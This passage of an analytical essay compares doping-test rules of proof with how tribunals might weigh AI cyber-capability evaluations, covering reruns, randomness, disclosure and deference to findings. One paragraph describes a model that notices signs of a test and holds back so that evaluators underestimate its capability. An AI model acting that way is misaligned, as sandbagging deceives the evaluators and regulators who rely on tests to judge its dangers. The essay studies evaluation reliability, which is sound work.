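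Because models are updated often, a rerun may not test the same version as the evaluator did. The institute ran its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin, and OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards. If the developer offered the public version for a rerun and it refused to attack the network, the tribunal would learn that the safeguards worked, but not whether the original finding was right. Using a stored copy with a matching hash avoids this problem. That version may be out of use by the time of the hearing, which might change what the regulator should do about the finding but would not make the finding wrong.

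Random variation weakens the analogy further. The steroid in two bottles of the same urine has the same isotope value, so two careful measurements should roughly agree. A language model's output is partly random, so it can take a different route through the same network each time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes, but the median was 15.4 hours. If a second evaluator had stopped every run at 15 hours, it would have recorded about half of these successes as failures.

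In doping, a B sample that fails to confirm the A result normally ends the case. Applying that rule to a single rerun of an AI evaluation would throw out many correct findings. If a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, one rerun after a genuine success will fail 40 per cent of the time. Ten reruns would all fail only about once in 10,000 times. The parties would have to agree on the number of runs, and on how many successes count as confirmation, before the reruns began, because afterwards each side would favour whichever rule suited the results.

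Unlike a urine sample, a model may also notice signs of a test, such as a company network without any real users, and act differently. If it holds back, the evaluator will underestimate what it can do. It might instead attack more freely because no real company appears to be at risk, but a capability threshold concerns what the model is able to do, not what it is willing to do. It cannot display a skill it lacks, though it might reproduce a solution it saw in training. Recognizing a test therefore threatens a finding that a model is safe more than a finding that it is dangerous.

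A rerun helps little with this, because the stored model will encounter the same clues. LNDD's B analysis had the same limitation, since it repeated the single-ion fault in the T/E test. Testing the model on a differently built range would be a better check. Storing the model does help with solutions that leak later. Unlike a newer version, a copy saved in November cannot have learned from anything published in December, provided it has no internet access during the test.

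### Five choices

Anyone writing a rule of proof for AI evaluators would have to make five choices. The table shows how an advocate of each position would probably make them.

| Choice | Strong presumption | No presumption | Conditional presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tribunal presumes | Correct procedure and a valid method | Nothing | Correct procedure, after disclosure |
| What counts as a fault | A breach of the written standard | Any serious weakness | A breach of the standard or of the evaluator's published plan |
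| What the challenger must show | A breach that could reasonably have caused the finding | Nothing at first | The same as under a strong presumption, unless records are missing |
| Who gets the evidence | The developer gets a fixed set of documents | Each side gets what the tribunal orders | Both sides get the logs, a rerun and an independent expert |
| A finding that the model is below the threshold | Equal deference | No deference | Less deference |

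The Veerpalu case is a warning about validity, because the laboratory carried out the test properly but one of the growth hormone limits was too low. A new AI test has even less evidence to support it. The models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, so the range had no track record, and by the time it has one, it may be too easy for newer models. The National Cyber Security Centre's review might satisfy a condition like the 2027 Code's, which accepts either approval after consultation or peer review. But a review of the network's defences cannot establish that a model that takes over this network could take over real ones. According to Thesis9, the range was smaller than most company networks and had no security team responding to the attack.

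An advocate of the strong presumption could fairly reply that developers would then dispute the same test in case after case. Lallukka's case suggests that this is manageable, since WADA won it with a better study before the presumption of validity came into force. An evaluator that has good evidence for a test can reuse that evidence in later disputes.

Judging an evaluator only against a written standard is a weak check if the standard requires little. The majority in the first Landis decision held that better custody practice at other laboratories was irrelevant because WADA did not require it. The International Standard for Laboratories was at least detailed enough for Landis to prove three departures from it. AI capability tests have no comparable standard, so under the same approach an evaluator could work carelessly without breaking any rule. Going back to the test used in doping cases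 before 2003, "acceptable standards of scientific practice", would make findings too easy to challenge, because a rich developer could always find an expert who would have done something differently.

An evaluator could fill much of the gap by publishing its procedure before the test, and the tribunal would hold it to that procedure. The misconfiguration in Zero Energy would then be a departure from the published plan, even without a detailed general standard. The drawback is that stricter promises give opponents more to attack, as LNDD's monthly linearity check showed. The general standard would therefore need to set a minimum, so that evaluators could not escape challenge by promising very little.

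Jenkins's case supports the 2009 wording on causation. She escaped a ban because of the different-analyst rule, although two laboratories had found the same steroid. Requiring a possible link between the breach and the finding makes such outcomes less likely. This requirement should also be easier for a developer to meet than for an athlete, because the developer can often correct the fault, rerun its own model and see whether the result changes.

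The requirement works badly when the evaluator has destroyed the evidence, as LNDD's technicians did when they overwrote runs. AI evaluations can be logged automatically with little effort, so an evaluator has little excuse for missing records. It would be reasonable for the loss of a relevant log to shift the burden of proof, even if there is no evidence of what the log contained.

Landis's greatest practical difficulty was getting access to evidence. In an AI dispute, different parties would need access to different things. A developer has the model and plenty of experts, so it mainly needs the evaluator's logs. An evaluator needs continued access to the model. A person harmed by a model, who might want to contest a finding that it was safe, has neither the logs nor access to the model. Disclosure rules written only for developers would leave that person worse off than Landis was.

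Independent experts may be scarce in AI disputes. In doping, the laboratories' code of ethics discouraged testimony for athletes. AI evaluators have no such code, but many depend on developers for access, and some may hesitate to testify against a company whose next model they hope to test. The tribunal could appoint its own expert. In disputes over scientific validity at CAS, only WADA can insist on such an appointment, but an AI rule could give both sides that right.

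The last choice is how much deference to give a finding that a model did not cross the threshold. Landis said he had injected EPO for weeks in 2003 without testing positive. A negative doping test never proved that an athlete was clean, and the Code's burden-shifting rule covers only adverse findings. A developer has more to gain from a negative result, because it may rely on one to release a model or to defend itself in court.

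A tribunal should trust an evaluator's procedure equally whether the result is good or bad for the developer, but a model's failure in a test does not show that it cannot succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even 12 failures in 12 runs are compatible with a success rate of about 22 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A tribunal could presume that the evaluator ran the test as it described, but a developer that wanted to rely on the failures would still have to show how hard the evaluator had tried to make the model succeed.
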